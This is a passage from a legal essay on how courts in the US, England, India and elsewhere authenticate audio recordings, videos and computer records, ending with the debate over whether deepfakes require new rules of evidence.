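Forensic audio examiners later adopted the list as the "Seven Tenets of Audio Authenticity", according to Acoustics Today (2015). It had less legal authority than that name implies, because the appeals court never ruled on it. Judge Lumbard (1959), in the appeal of *United States v. McKeever*, reversed the convictions mainly because the trial judge had withheld grand jury testimony that the defence could have used against two prosecution witnesses.

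The appeal concerned a different tape, which McKeever had made of Jack Ball with a small machine hidden under his coat. It ran for 43 minutes, of which only the last 16 were reasonably clear. McKeever and others persuaded the trial judge, without the jury present, that the tape was authentic. The judge still refused to play it to the jurors, though he let the defence read them Ball's words from a transcript. Lumbard approved because the tape was full of McKeever's statements in his own favour, and McKeever had not testified, so playing it would have let him give evidence without an oath or cross-examination. McKeever had also known that the machine was running, while Ball presumably had not. Even an unedited recording can mislead a jury in this way, and only the list's item about good faith comes close to addressing the problem.

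In a footnote, Lumbard left open whether the jury had heard enough to authenticate the tape. He thought Ball's admissions alone would probably not have been enough.

### From requirements to guidance

In *United States v. Harold McMillan* (1974), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit adopted all seven requirements but applied them leniently. A paid informant in Minneapolis, Beverly Johnson, had arranged by telephone to buy heroin from McMillan while a drug agent recorded the calls. McMillan argued that nobody had shown the tapes to be accurate or identified him as the other speaker. Judge Webster found the agent's testimony sufficient on accuracy, because the agent had heard Johnson's side of each call as he recorded it and had replayed the tape in her presence immediately afterwards. McMillan's conduct identified him as the other speaker, since he had come to Johnson's apartment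 and done what the man on the telephone had arranged to do.

Webster also wanted judges to tell jurors to trust what they heard over what they read in a transcript. Jurors may find this hard to do, since experiments have found that a transcript can change what people hear in unclear audio.

Three years later, the Fifth Circuit went further in *United States v. Biggins* (1977). Ulysses Biggins had sold an ounce of heroin in an informant's apartment, and an officer across the street had recorded the sale. Judge Goldberg neither adopted nor rejected the full list, but he kept four items: a competent operator, accurate equipment, no material alterations, and identified speakers. He put the burden on the government because it knew how its tapes had been made, while defendants often first heard them in court. He also thought tapes were more dangerous than photographs because some alterations might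 be impossible to detect.

The government then failed to prove much of this. It did not show that the officer had been trained. An unknown person had copied the tape and filtered out noise, and no witness said that it was unaltered. Goldberg still upheld its admission, because the informant and a federal agent had both been in the room and their descriptions of the conversation matched the tape exactly. He preferred strict compliance, but he did not want a judge who knew that a recording was accurate to exclude it out of "formalistic adherence" to a test.

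The Supreme Court of California had worried about this kind of circularity in *Bowley*, where an accomplice vouched for a film that was supposed to corroborate her. Here two government witnesses supported the tape, and a jury would naturally take the tape as support for them. If they had been lying, a doctored tape would have matched their lies. The reasoning still holds in most cases, because inventing Biggins's half of a conversation in his own voice would have been extremely difficult in 1975. A splicer could only rearrange or remove what Biggins had really said.

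The two circuits kept their separate formulas, and in *United States v. Floyd* (1982) the Fifth Circuit said it did not recognise the Eighth Circuit's test. The tests differed less in practice than this suggests. According to a Justice Department memorandum for prosecutors, the person who made the recording satisfies the first two of the Fifth Circuit's four items by testifying that he knew the equipment and that it was working. By 1988 the Eighth Circuit was warning against applying its own list in a "mechanical or wooden" way.

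### Two murdered spouses

New York's highest court took the stricter view in a murder case. Raymond Ely was found strangled in his station wagon in Albany in February 1982, the day before his first scheduled overnight visit with his young son. Robert Huntington admitted killing him and testified that Ely's estranged wife, Karen, had recruited him and held her husband's wrists. The best evidence of her motive was three tapes of telephone calls that Raymond had recorded months earlier, on his lawyer's advice, for use in the divorce. On the tapes, Karen repeatedly said he would get visits "over my dead body".

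In *People v. Ely*, Karen Ely conceded that the woman's voice on the tapes was hers and recalled making some of the statements. Judge Meyer (1986) held that this was not enough, because New York required clear and convincing proof that a tape was genuine and unaltered, and her concession did not rule out alteration. The custody evidence was weak. Raymond had kept two of the tapes in a shopping bag, first in the living room and then in a bedroom closet, where his roommate found them after his death. His lawyer had kept the third on file, but only after Raymond had held it for perhaps a month. The court ordered a new trial, partly for this reason and partly because the jury had heard repeated references to an old arson charge against her.

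The court had a point about the concession. A wife who hears herself say "over my dead body" can honestly agree that she said it without remembering the question that came before. Raymond was best placed to cut that question. He was making evidence for a lawsuit against her, and he could no longer be cross-examined at the trial. But Karen had been on the calls. Because she gave evidence, unlike a defendant who exercises the right to silence, she could have told the jury about anything important that the tapes left out.

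The Michigan Supreme Court faced nearly the same facts in *People v. Berkey* (1991) and reached the opposite result. At a man's trial for murdering his wife, the jury heard conversations between them that she had taped several months before her death. Michigan had borrowed a seven-part test from a legal encyclopaedia in 1969, and an appeal court reversed the husband's convictions because the prosecution had not authenticated the tapes properly. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. The state had since adopted its own version of Rule 901, which contains no such list, and a neighbour had recognised both voices. The husband had also played the jury another of the tapes, in which the couple sounded more conciliatory. Michigan judges still follow the decision. The jury resolves any real dispute over whether a recording is genuine, according to the Michigan Courts' *Audiotaped Evidence*.

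New York's standard sounds more demanding than it usually is. Its courts accept any of four foundations:

- someone who took part in the conversation says that the tape is complete, accurate and unaltered;
- someone who overheard or recorded the conversation says the same;
- a participant testifies, and an expert who has examined the tape reports no sign of splicing or alteration;
- the people who handled the tape account for its custody from the recording to the trial.

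The first is by far the easiest. In *People v. Arena* (1978), a New York appeal court refused to treat tapes like seized drugs, for which the prosecution may have to account for every change of hands. Someone who was in a conversation can recognise it on tape, whereas one bag of white powder looks like any other. The state's highest court agreed the next year that the victim's uncontradicted testimony was enough, given "the absence of any indication that the tape had been altered". The standard is therefore hardest to meet when the participant who made the tape is dead, as Raymond Ely was, or leaves out a necessary part of the testimony. In one custody case, a mother identified her own voice and her child's on a recording but did not testify that it was unaltered. An appeal court held that the judge should not have admitted it, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Inadvertent Recording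 of a Conversation Between Mother and Child*. Adding that statement might have been enough, but a dishonest parent could have made it falsely, so the rule gives limited protection against a forger who is willing to lie on oath.

### The English cases

In *R v Maqsud Ali* (1966), the English Court of Criminal Appeal refused to set exhaustive rules for admitting tape recordings. Police had left two murder suspects alone in a room with a hidden microphone. The men spoke a Punjabi dialect, so the jury had to rely on translations as well as on the tape. The court saw no difference in principle between a tape and a photograph. It held that a tape was admissible if the prosecution proved its accuracy and identified the voices, but it advised caution with such evidence.

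Two trial judges then had to decide what to do when the defence said somebody had tampered with the tapes. In *R v Stevenson* (1971), Mr Justice Kilner Brown heard evidence that someone had had the chance to interfere with the original recording, and that peculiarities in the tape suggested someone might have done so. He excluded the tape because he thought a judge had no alternative once it was likely that the tape in court was not the original.

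In *R v Robson* (1972), reporters from *The Times* had recorded two London detectives in conversations that pointed to corruption. The defence challenged the tapes with expert evidence. Mr Justice Shaw looked for evidence of where the recordings had come from and what had happened to them up to the trial. He was satisfied on the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not, and admitted them. He declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt at that stage because the judge would then be doing the jury's job.

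English judges asked for more than Rule 901 would soon require in American federal courts, but they did not use a checklist. Kilner Brown and Shaw reached different results because they heard different evidence about particular tapes. This approach depends on someone being able to find a tape's peculiarities.

### The gap in the Watergate tape

The most famous search for such peculiarities began in Washington the following year. Prosecutors investigating the burglary at the Watergate building had demanded President Nixon's recordings of his conversations. On the tape for 20 June 1972, three days after the burglary, a conversation between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, gave way to a buzz that lasted 18½ minutes. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she might have accidentally caused about five minutes of it by pressing the wrong key and keeping her foot on the machine's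 pedal during a telephone call. Judge John Sirica appointed six experts, chosen jointly by the White House and the special prosecutor, to examine the tape. Acoustics Today calls the episode a turning point for forensic acoustics in the United States.

The panel looked for splices and for the magnetic marks that a tape recorder leaves when someone stops recording. As the tape moves, it passes an erase head, which wipes off the old sound, and then a record head, which lays down the new. When recording stops, the current to both heads cuts out, and each leaves a small mark on the tape. The marks are as far apart as the heads, and their shape varies with the design of the machine. They are invisible until an examiner applies a liquid containing fine magnetic particles, which gather where the magnetism changes. The panel also studied the waveform and frequencies of the buzz, and made test recordings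 on the White House machines for comparison.

One accidental erasure would have left one start mark and one stop mark. The panel found several sets of marks within the buzz and concluded in its May 1974 report that somebody had erased and re-recorded the tape in at least five separate segments, and perhaps as many as nine. The marks matched a Uher 5000, the model Woods had used, and someone had to work its keys by hand to make them, because the pedal could not. The experts judged that the tape was the original, that the erased part had probably contained speech, and that no known method could recover it.

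Critics proposed that a failing part in the recorder's power supply had made the marks. The panel considered and rejected that explanation. It did not say who had pressed the keys or whether they had meant to destroy evidence, because the marks could not show either.

The experts had the unusual advantage of working with the original tape and the machine that had probably erased it, and they had about six months. If the White House had handed over only a copy, it would not have had the stop marks from the first machine, although traces of the interruptions might still have been audible. Few litigants could have paid for a comparable examination. Still, the case made it plausible that tampering with a tape would leave evidence, which helped to justify relaxing the rules. A party that seriously disputed a recording could hire an examiner.

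### A credible claim of alteration

Colorado later required extra proof only when there was such a dispute. In 1979 its supreme court had approved the four items from *Biggins* and required clear and convincing evidence that a tape was authentic. The state's version of Rule 901 took effect a few months later, but some judges kept using the old test, and in *People v. Baca* (2015) an appeals court treated it as nearly mandatory. A party offering a recording needed a witness who had heard the conversation or one who could vouch for the recording process. Under that rule, a defendant could not get a recorded jail call admitted.

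The question came up again after Daniel Gonzales broke into a man's house in Denver and killed him. A relative going through the victim's papers found an answering-machine cassette with documents about an earlier burglary. On the cassette, a caller said he had the victim's pyjamas and jeans and would return them. A detective who had interviewed Gonzales said the caller's voice was similar to Gonzales's. The recording would have been inadmissible under *Baca* because no witness had heard the caller leave the message and nobody could say how well the machine worked.

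In *People v. Gonzales*, the appeal court refused to follow *Baca*. Judge Berger (2019) described a Washington murder victim who had carried a tape recorder to meet his killer, and whose recording the authorities found during the autopsy. He also imagined a serial killer who kept a spoken diary. A rule that required a witness to the recording could exclude both, although each would be powerful evidence and hard to explain as a forgery. He accepted that falsifying recordings had become easier since 1979, and that almost anyone with a computer and the right software could now do it. But he did not think the general possibility of forgery justified strict rules when nobody had made a "colorable claim", one with some plausible basis, that a particular recording had been altered.

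One of the other judges had also sat in *Baca* and thought both results were correct. Many inmates share a jail telephone, so it makes sense to ask for more proof of the speaker's identity. A cassette in a murdered man's house raised less doubt about who the speaker was.

The state's supreme court unanimously agreed with the appeal court's approach. In *Gonzales v. People*, Justice Hood (2020) held that the low standard applies when there is no evidence of alteration or fabrication, and that recognising a voice can meet it. If there is a "valid question or claim" of falsification, a trial judge might insist on a witness to the conversation or on proof that the recording process was reliable. He acknowledged that several federal appeals courts still ask for proof of accuracy, but said they often cite older cases without addressing the wording of Rule 901.

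The approach suited the facts because Gonzales had confessed to the killing and to the earlier burglary, in which he took some of the victim's clothes, and he never said that the message was fake. The approach is harder to apply to the voicemail dispute between the former husband and wife. She swears that she never left the message, but she has no marks on a tape to point to. Hood left open whether a bare denial on oath counts as evidence of fabrication. If it does, anyone willing to lie can force the other side to find more proof. If it does not, a message that really was made with a clone of her voice gets no extra scrutiny unless the forger made a mistake that she can find and afford to prove, and even then the low standard still applies.

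## Computer records and digital files

Cutting a tape leaves a joint, and stopping a tape recorder leaves magnetic marks on the tape. A digital recording is a list of numbers, so deleting a sentence and saving the file produces a shorter list, with no joint for an examiner to find. Editing software may leave other traces, for instance in the metadata (information stored with a file about when and how a device made it), but a forger can often change those too. A digital copy can also match the original exactly, so examining the original may reveal no more than examining the copy.

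American courts mostly extended to computers the approach they had worked out for X-rays and bank cameras.

### Evidence about the system

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The drafters' note, in Justia's *Rule 902*, mentions computers as a recent example of such a system. To authenticate a log of cash withdrawals, a bank could call an employee to explain how the cash machine records each card number and time, and how she retrieved the entries.

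Lawyers seem to use Rule 901(b)(9) less than one might expect. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The offering party had relied on it in just two of them. Judges rarely write opinions about a foundation that nobody disputes, so the true number of uses is probably higher.

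The essay also found that courts using the rule confuse the question of whether a printout came from a particular computer with the question of whether what the computer recorded is true. A screenshot can come from Google Earth and still have a marker in the wrong place. Yet the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court has said that a party authenticating such an image would have to show that Google Earth is reliable and accurate. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data from a UPS delivery truck as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

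The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants the rule repealed. Judges normally apply the more-likely-than-not standard to the reliability of an expert's method, but under Rule 901 they apply only the low standard to the accuracy of a process. Daniel Capra agreed that reliability did not belong in an authentication rule. He advised the evidence committee against repeal, however, because parties might need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales. (Proposed Rule 707 would displace it for AI output offered without an expert.)

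The Supreme Court of Connecticut had set a more demanding test of this kind in *State v. Swinton* (2004). Prosecutors accused Alfred Swinton of murdering a woman whose body had bite marks on it, and offered two sets of computer images as evidence. An investigator had made the first set with a program called Lucis, which brought out details too faint to see in a photograph of a bite mark. The second set, made with Adobe Photoshop, showed images of Swinton's teeth laid over the mark.

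The court wanted a witness who understood the process well enough to be cross-examined about it. The offering party had to show that the equipment was standard and in good order, the operator was qualified, the procedures for entering and retrieving data were proper, the software was reliable, the operator had used it correctly, and the exhibit was the resulting output. The investigator could answer questions about these points, and jurors could compare his enhanced picture with the original. The dentist who presented the overlays could not answer them, because someone else had made the overlays and he did not know how the program worked. The court held that the judge should have excluded the overlays, but it upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless.

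The dentist later withdrew his opinion that Swinton had made the marks, and DNA tests excluded him. A judge threw out the conviction in 2017. As far as anyone knows, the Lucis picture was a faithful enhancement of a real photograph, and the investigator had explained it properly. The dentist drew the wrong conclusion from the marks, and testimony about the software would not have exposed that mistake.

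The best-known American opinion on electronic evidence is *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), which arose from an insurance dispute over a yacht struck by lightning. The yacht's owners and their insurer each asked for judgment without a trial and attached emails that neither side had authenticated. Paul Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, denied both requests and wrote a long guide to what they should have done. He applied the existing rules on relevance, authenticity, hearsay, originals and unfair prejudice to electronic material in turn, without proposing special rules for computers.

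Lawyers still cite *Lorraine* for the point that authentication "is not a high barrier", as in EDRM's *Authentication of Surveillance Video by Lay Witness Under Silent Witness Doctrine*. The parties in *Lorraine* failed because they had made no attempt to authenticate their evidence. Grimm later defended the same approach in an article with Capra and the lawyer Gregory Joseph. They wrote that the standards in Rule 901 were designed to be flexible enough for every form of evidence, but accepted that a party might struggle to convince a court that nobody had altered or hacked a file.

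### Certificates and hash values

The next changes to the federal rules made authentication cheaper. At Chelsea Manning's 2013 court-martial for leaking classified files, prosecutors wanted to use a 2009 web page on which WikiLeaks had listed the leaks it most wanted. They had a copy from the Wayback Machine, which automatically saves web pages. According to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), the judge would admit the copy only if the archive's custodian came from San Francisco to Maryland to testify.

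Since 1 December 2017, a qualified person has been able to sign a certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. Before trial, the offering party must give written notice and let the other side inspect the record and the certificate. According to the committee notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, parties often paid for a witness whose evidence the other side then conceded or never challenged. The rules did not lower the standard of proof, because a certificate must contain information that would be enough to authenticate the item if the signer testified to it in court.

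Examiners usually check a copy by comparing its hash value with the original's. A hash function is a published procedure that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces a number 256 binary digits long, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one pixel or comma gives a completely different one. The number of possible values is 78 digits long, so the chance of two different files having the same value by accident is negligible.

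A police technician who copies the data from a phone can compute hash values for the original data and the copy. If the values match, the copy is exact. If she computes the copy's value again just before trial and it is the same, nobody has changed the copy in the meantime. *Who's Amending the Federal Rules Anyway* (Quartararo 2018) points out that someone therefore has to compute the first value when collecting the file. It adds that lawyers often convert documents to another format before exchanging them, which changes the value. A mismatch is thus weak evidence of forgery unless someone has ruled out the innocent explanations.

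Matching hash values do not show that a recording was genuine when it was first hashed. Suppose the man in the voicemail dispute had cloned his former wife's voice on Monday, put the recording on his phone, and taken the phone to an examiner on Tuesday. The hash values would match at trial, but they would prove only that the jury was hearing exactly what had been on his phone on Tuesday. Signed provenance records are an attempt to start the checking earlier, when the device makes the recording.

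Researchers have also shown how to construct two different files with the same hash value under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. A forger who prepares both files in advance could show one to an examiner and later substitute the other. The method does not let him alter a file made by an honest person without changing its hash value.

According to the committee notes, certificates settle only part of a dispute. A defendant can agree that the prosecution has an exact copy of his hard drive and still argue that someone else put the incriminating file there. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* gives a harder example, in which a plaintiff named Moreno says an accident badly injured her legs. The defendant offers a photograph from her ex-husband's phone that shows her dancing a few weeks later, but she says her ex-husband used Photoshop to put her in it. A certificate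 could establish how a technician retrieved the photograph from the phone, leaving only the Photoshop claim in dispute. But it would not help the judge or jury decide whether the photograph had been altered, and Moreno might have to hire an expert.

### Maryland tightens its test, then relaxes it

Social-media pages raised a simpler worry, since anyone can open an account in someone else's name. Maryland's highest court at first responded by requiring more proof. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), prosecutors offered a printout from MySpace, an early social network, to show that the defendant's girlfriend had threatened a witness with the warning "snitches get stitches". An investigator had matched the page to her by a photograph, a date of birth and a home town.

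The court held that these details were not enough to show that she had created the page or written the threat. Justice Watts (2024) recounts in *Christopher Mooney v. State of Maryland* that the court suggested asking the supposed author, searching her device, or getting records from the company. Two judges dissented because they read Rule 901 as setting only the low standard. Lawyers elsewhere began to contrast a strict "Maryland approach" with the more lenient approach of Texas courts.

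Maryland itself abandoned the Maryland approach after four years. In *Sublet v. State* (2015), the same court decided three social-media cases together and adopted the dissenters' test, which federal appeals courts were already using. It still upheld the exclusion of some Facebook pages in Sublet's own case. In 2020 the court added that the offering party "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity". In that case, prosecutors wanted to show that a man had removed an alleged accomplice from his Facebook friends soon after an attempted robbery. The timing helped persuade the court that the man had made the change himself.

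The court had changed its reading of the rule by 2015, but Watts does not suggest that false profiles had become rarer or easier to detect. Watts also mentions no fake that juries had accepted under the lenient test and no genuine page that *Griffin* had kept out, so it is hard to say whether either reading produced more accurate verdicts.

*Mooney v. State* (2024) extended the lenient test to video. In September 2021, Joshua Zimmerman was sitting in his car outside a cannabis dispensary in Baltimore when someone shot him in the back. Zimmerman had just insulted Christopher Mooney and watched him walk past, but he did not see who fired. A camera on a nearby house recorded the shooting in a silent video lasting 1 minute 51 seconds.

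At trial, Zimmerman testified that the video was accurate and that he saw no sign of editing. A detective testified that he got the video from a resident with a camera on an outside wall. No witness met the illustration theory's requirement of having seen the whole event, or the silent-witness rule's requirement of explaining how the camera system worked.

Watts held that prosecutors could rely on circumstantial evidence instead. Zimmerman could confirm what happened seconds before and after the shots, and the recording came from someone with no connection to Zimmerman, Mooney or the police. Mooney's lawyer had said there was "no way to know if that video's been altered", but had never alleged that anyone altered it.

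Justice Gould dissented. He argued that someone who wanted to frame Mooney would change as little as possible, perhaps only the gunman's appearance, and leave the rest for Zimmerman to confirm. He also listed questions that the evidence did not answer:

- What kind of camera was it, and where did it store its recordings?
- When did the detective receive the video, and was it the original or a copy?
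- Who made any copy, and how?
- Who could have got at the file before and after the detective received it?

Gould stressed that he had no reason to think the video false. He would have cut the seconds showing the shooting and ordered a new trial.

Gould is right that an accurate beginning and end do little to rule out a small change in the middle. The resident is better evidence because, like the bank in *Taylor*, he had no known reason to frame anyone. But the bank could also account for its film from the camera onwards. The prosecution in *Mooney* could have come closer to that by asking its own detective a few more questions. Watts herself wrote that authenticating video with circumstantial evidence would generally require more specific questioning than the prosecution's.

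All three opinions mention AI. Watts wrote that image generators might present "unique challenges", but judges could handle them "at this time" by applying existing methods vigilantly. Chief Justice Fader agreed and added that the rules might eventually have to change, though there was no sign of AI in this case. Gould thought the risk of fabricated evidence had never been greater and that the majority was lowering the standard for authentication.

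Courts can still overturn a conviction when a video was not properly authenticated. In March 2025 Maryland's intermediate appeal court reversed Donte Brown's convictions for murder and handgun offences because the trial judge had admitted two surveillance videos that the prosecution had not adequately authenticated. Judge Arthur (2025) wrote the unreported opinion. Seven months later, in *Campbell v. State*, the same court confirmed that a party can combine several methods of authenticating a video, in an opinion by Judge Ripken (2025).

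### England and the Horizon computer

English law at first had a stricter rule than any of these, but later dropped it. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could not use a computer-produced document to prove a fact stated in it without showing that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

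The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then applied a presumption that a computer was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not.

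Meanwhile, the Post Office was prosecuting subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, over money that seemed to be missing from their accounts. The figures came from its accounting software, Horizon, which could show shortfalls that did not exist. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. There had been 90 such convictions in the previous eleven years. Courts overturned some of the Horizon convictions, and Parliament then quashed most of the rest through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

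It is unclear how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. But if a court simply assumes that a computer is right, the defendant must show that it was wrong, just as under the presumption. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held the technical records that a subpostmaster would have needed to show this.

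Keeping section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a prosecutor did not need a computer expert to satisfy it. A store detective who knew the shop's tills could testify that they had been working properly. An employee who trusted Horizon could sincerely have given similar testimony. A requirement to disclose known faults would probably have helped subpostmasters more than a routine assurance that the system worked.

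The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course", and the presumption remained in place. Probable Futures, a research group based at Northumbria University, had urged the ministry to make the prosecution prove that its software was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment along those lines in February 2026.

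Peers discussed the subject again in the House of Lords in March, this time considering changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament. One complained that this would leave the presumption untouched. Lord Beamish suspected that the review had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without proper access to the system.

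The Post Office's Horizon system produced errors that stricter authentication would not have caught. A printout did come from Horizon, as the Post Office claimed, and its hash value would have matched the file on the server. Conversely, a phone in perfect working order can store and play a forged voicemail, so proving that the phone works does not expose the forgery.

*Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, argued that deepfakes made the amendment more important. But a test of whether hardware and software are reliable would not detect a deepfake, for the same reason. The ministry has treated the two problems separately. It wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not photographs, video and messages that a device merely records.

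### India's compulsory certificate

India kept a requirement much like the one England abandoned. Section 65B, added to India's Evidence Act in 2000, closely followed an English civil provision repealed five years earlier. A party offering a printout or an electronic copy had to produce a certificate from someone responsible for the device or its use. The certificate identified the record, described how it was produced, and covered matters such as whether the computer had been working properly. An owner who brought the original device to court and testified about it did not need a certificate.

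In *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014), India's Supreme Court held that the certificate was compulsory, overruling a 2005 decision that had let prosecutors prove telephone records by other means. A defeated election candidate had offered CDs of campaign songs and speeches without a certificate, and the court refused to consider them. Four years later, two judges excused parties who did not control the device, but a larger bench ended that exception in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020).

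The facts of the 2020 case show why people had wanted the exception. A challenger alleged that the winner of an election had filed his nomination papers after the deadline, and relied on video from the election office's own cameras. Officials gave him copies but refused his repeated requests for a signed certificate. The court excused the missing certificate because he had done everything he could to get one. It also said that a judge could order a reluctant custodian to produce a certificate, which helps a party who finds out in time that one is missing.

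Other parties have lost evidence that was very probably genuine. In 2022 the Supreme Court reconsidered Mohammad Arif's death sentence for an attack on Delhi's Red Fort. It disregarded the telephone call records because they lacked a proper certificate, but upheld the sentence on other evidence. The same year, in *Ravinder Singh v. State of Punjab*, it excluded call records from a murder case for the same reason, found the remaining evidence too weak, and acquitted the defendant. The court did not find the records false in either case. Telephone companies create such records automatically, usually before anyone is under suspicion, so they are among the records least likely to be forged.

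A new evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, replaced the old Act on 1 July 2024. Section 63 keeps the certificate and adds a second part for an expert to sign. The official form requires a hash value, and the functions it lists include MD5 and SHA-1. This should make it easier to show that nobody changed a file after the expert received it. But someone who has forged a recording on his own phone can sign the first part himself and give the expert the forged file, which will still produce a valid hash. The certificate can also hinder an honest party whose evidence is on somebody else's machine, because there may be no one willing to sign.

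## The case for keeping the existing rules

India has added to its certificate requirement, but some American lawyers would rather leave Rule 901 as it is. Cheng (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for this in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*.

### Trust in the medium and trust in the source

Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, starts from what he calls base rates of trust. Before examining an item, a factfinder has a rough idea of how often items of that kind are genuine. This estimate depends on how common forgery is, which depends partly on how hard forging is. People accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, and counterfeits are rare because notes have security features and governments pursue counterfeiters. Jurors don't give testimony that kind of trust, because any witness can lie. They consider the witness's motives and look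 for other evidence that supports the testimony, and the other side cross-examines.

New technology can change which kinds of documents are harder to forge. A handwritten note is harder to forge today than a printout, but when printing equipment was expensive, a printed letterhead was probably harder to forge than a handwritten note.

On this account, people trusted recordings because a good fake took special software, skill and hours of work, and a bad one was easy to spot. If anyone can make a passable fake in seconds, factfinders will stop trusting recordings so readily and will ask whether they believe the person offering them. Recordings will then carry less weight, but judges can keep applying the same admissibility test.

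Cheng thinks that if fakes were free to make and impossible to detect, a recording might have no value of its own, which would make Wigmore right that a photograph is nothing without a person to vouch for it. He thinks Wigmore had it backwards when fakes were hard to make, since it was the picture that made people believe the witness. If detection keeps pace, or phones start adding cryptographic markers to the images they take, recordings will keep some of their credibility. Either way, he argues, courts already have the concepts they need, as they did for earlier media.

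Other writers worry about the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake once everyone knows that fakes are easy to make. Cheng sees the suspicion that makes this possible as simply the adjustment he predicts.

### Whether jurors adjust

Cheng concedes that jurors who know little about deepfakes may trust recordings too much for a while. He compares this with two mistakes psychologists have documented, that laypeople overrate eyewitness identifications and wrongly believe they can spot a liar by his demeanour. Courts generally have no special rules for either problem and rely on cross-examination, expert evidence and, occasionally, a warning to the jury.

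Cheng's comparison with liars and eyewitnesses gives his argument little support. People have judged both for as long as there have been trials, and by his own account they still get both wrong. A few years of seeing deepfakes online may not teach them any faster. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), which he cites, New Jersey's supreme court also went further than warning jurors. It required jury instructions on eyewitness reliability and added a hearing at which the judge screens the identification. Cheng acknowledges this in a footnote and says it raises the broader question of when judges should screen evidence instead of deferring to juries.

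Jurors also have little experience to learn from. A shopkeeper who takes a counterfeit note usually finds out when the bank refuses it, but nobody tells jurors when they have believed a fake. Most of what they know will come from fakes that somebody exposed, such as the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Fakes could be much rarer in court than online, or more common in some kinds of case, so jurors who judge by what they see online could be too suspicious or too trusting.

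Daniel Capra answered the essay in a memorandum for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Capra wrote that he foresees a "lengthy period of jurors being fooled by deepfakes" even if Cheng is right about the long run, and that a higher standard could protect jurors during that period. He also objected that giving all videos less weight would affect real ones as well as fakes, and asked why courts would stop distinguishing between the two. He called the essay nihilistic because it seemed to let lawyers routinely dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

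To see why the general discount matters, suppose that 70 of every 100 disputed recordings are genuine, and that nobody can tell which by watching or listening. Even jurors who discount recordings by exactly the right amount will think each one 70% likely to be genuine. In civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not, they will believe all 100, including the 30 fakes. In criminal cases, none of the 100 could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt by itself, so prosecutors would lose much of the benefit of the 70 genuine ones.

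Cheng would have judges separate the recordings by source. They should start from the base rate, then raise it for film from a bank with no stake in the case and lower it for a recording that a litigant made alone at home. Capra's charge of nihilism is therefore unfair. A higher standard would not by itself separate genuine recordings from fakes either, because a judge who thought each recording 70% likely to be genuine would still admit all 100. Both approaches require other evidence about the particular recording. There may be plenty for a shop's surveillance video but very little for a voice message that only relatives can identify.

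If jurors rely on witnesses instead of recordings, Cheng expects people from distrusted groups to find it harder to prove their cases, and doubts that evidence law can do much about it. These people may have gained the most from trustworthy recordings, since a video of an arrest could contradict an officer whom the jury would otherwise have believed.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer, argued in 2020 that the courts' existing protections would hold up against deepfakes. Starling Lab (2026) quotes her on $9,000 cameras that support C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records. She fears that courts will more readily believe people who can afford these cameras than people with ordinary smartphones. That could happen even if the rules didn't change.

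### Waiting for more cases

The evidence committee turned down a general rule on authenticating digital evidence in 2014 because it thought the existing rules were flexible enough, according to Cheng. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* attributes the committee's similar restraint on deepfakes to "the courts' existing methods for evaluating authenticity" and the small number of deepfakes seen in court so far. Jonathan Mayer, formerly the Justice Department's chief AI officer, told NBC News that he and his colleagues had also generally found existing law sufficient, although they planned for a rapid change. Most of the federal judges who answered a recent survey nevertheless favoured issuing a rule.

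Canadian courts are also relying on older law, and some litigators are uneasy about it. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that no Canadian civil court had published a ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence by late October 2026. Emily Hazlett, a class-action defence lawyer, said that the few known cases were typically criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fake. She warned against taking "false comfort" from this, because nobody detects a successful deepfake.

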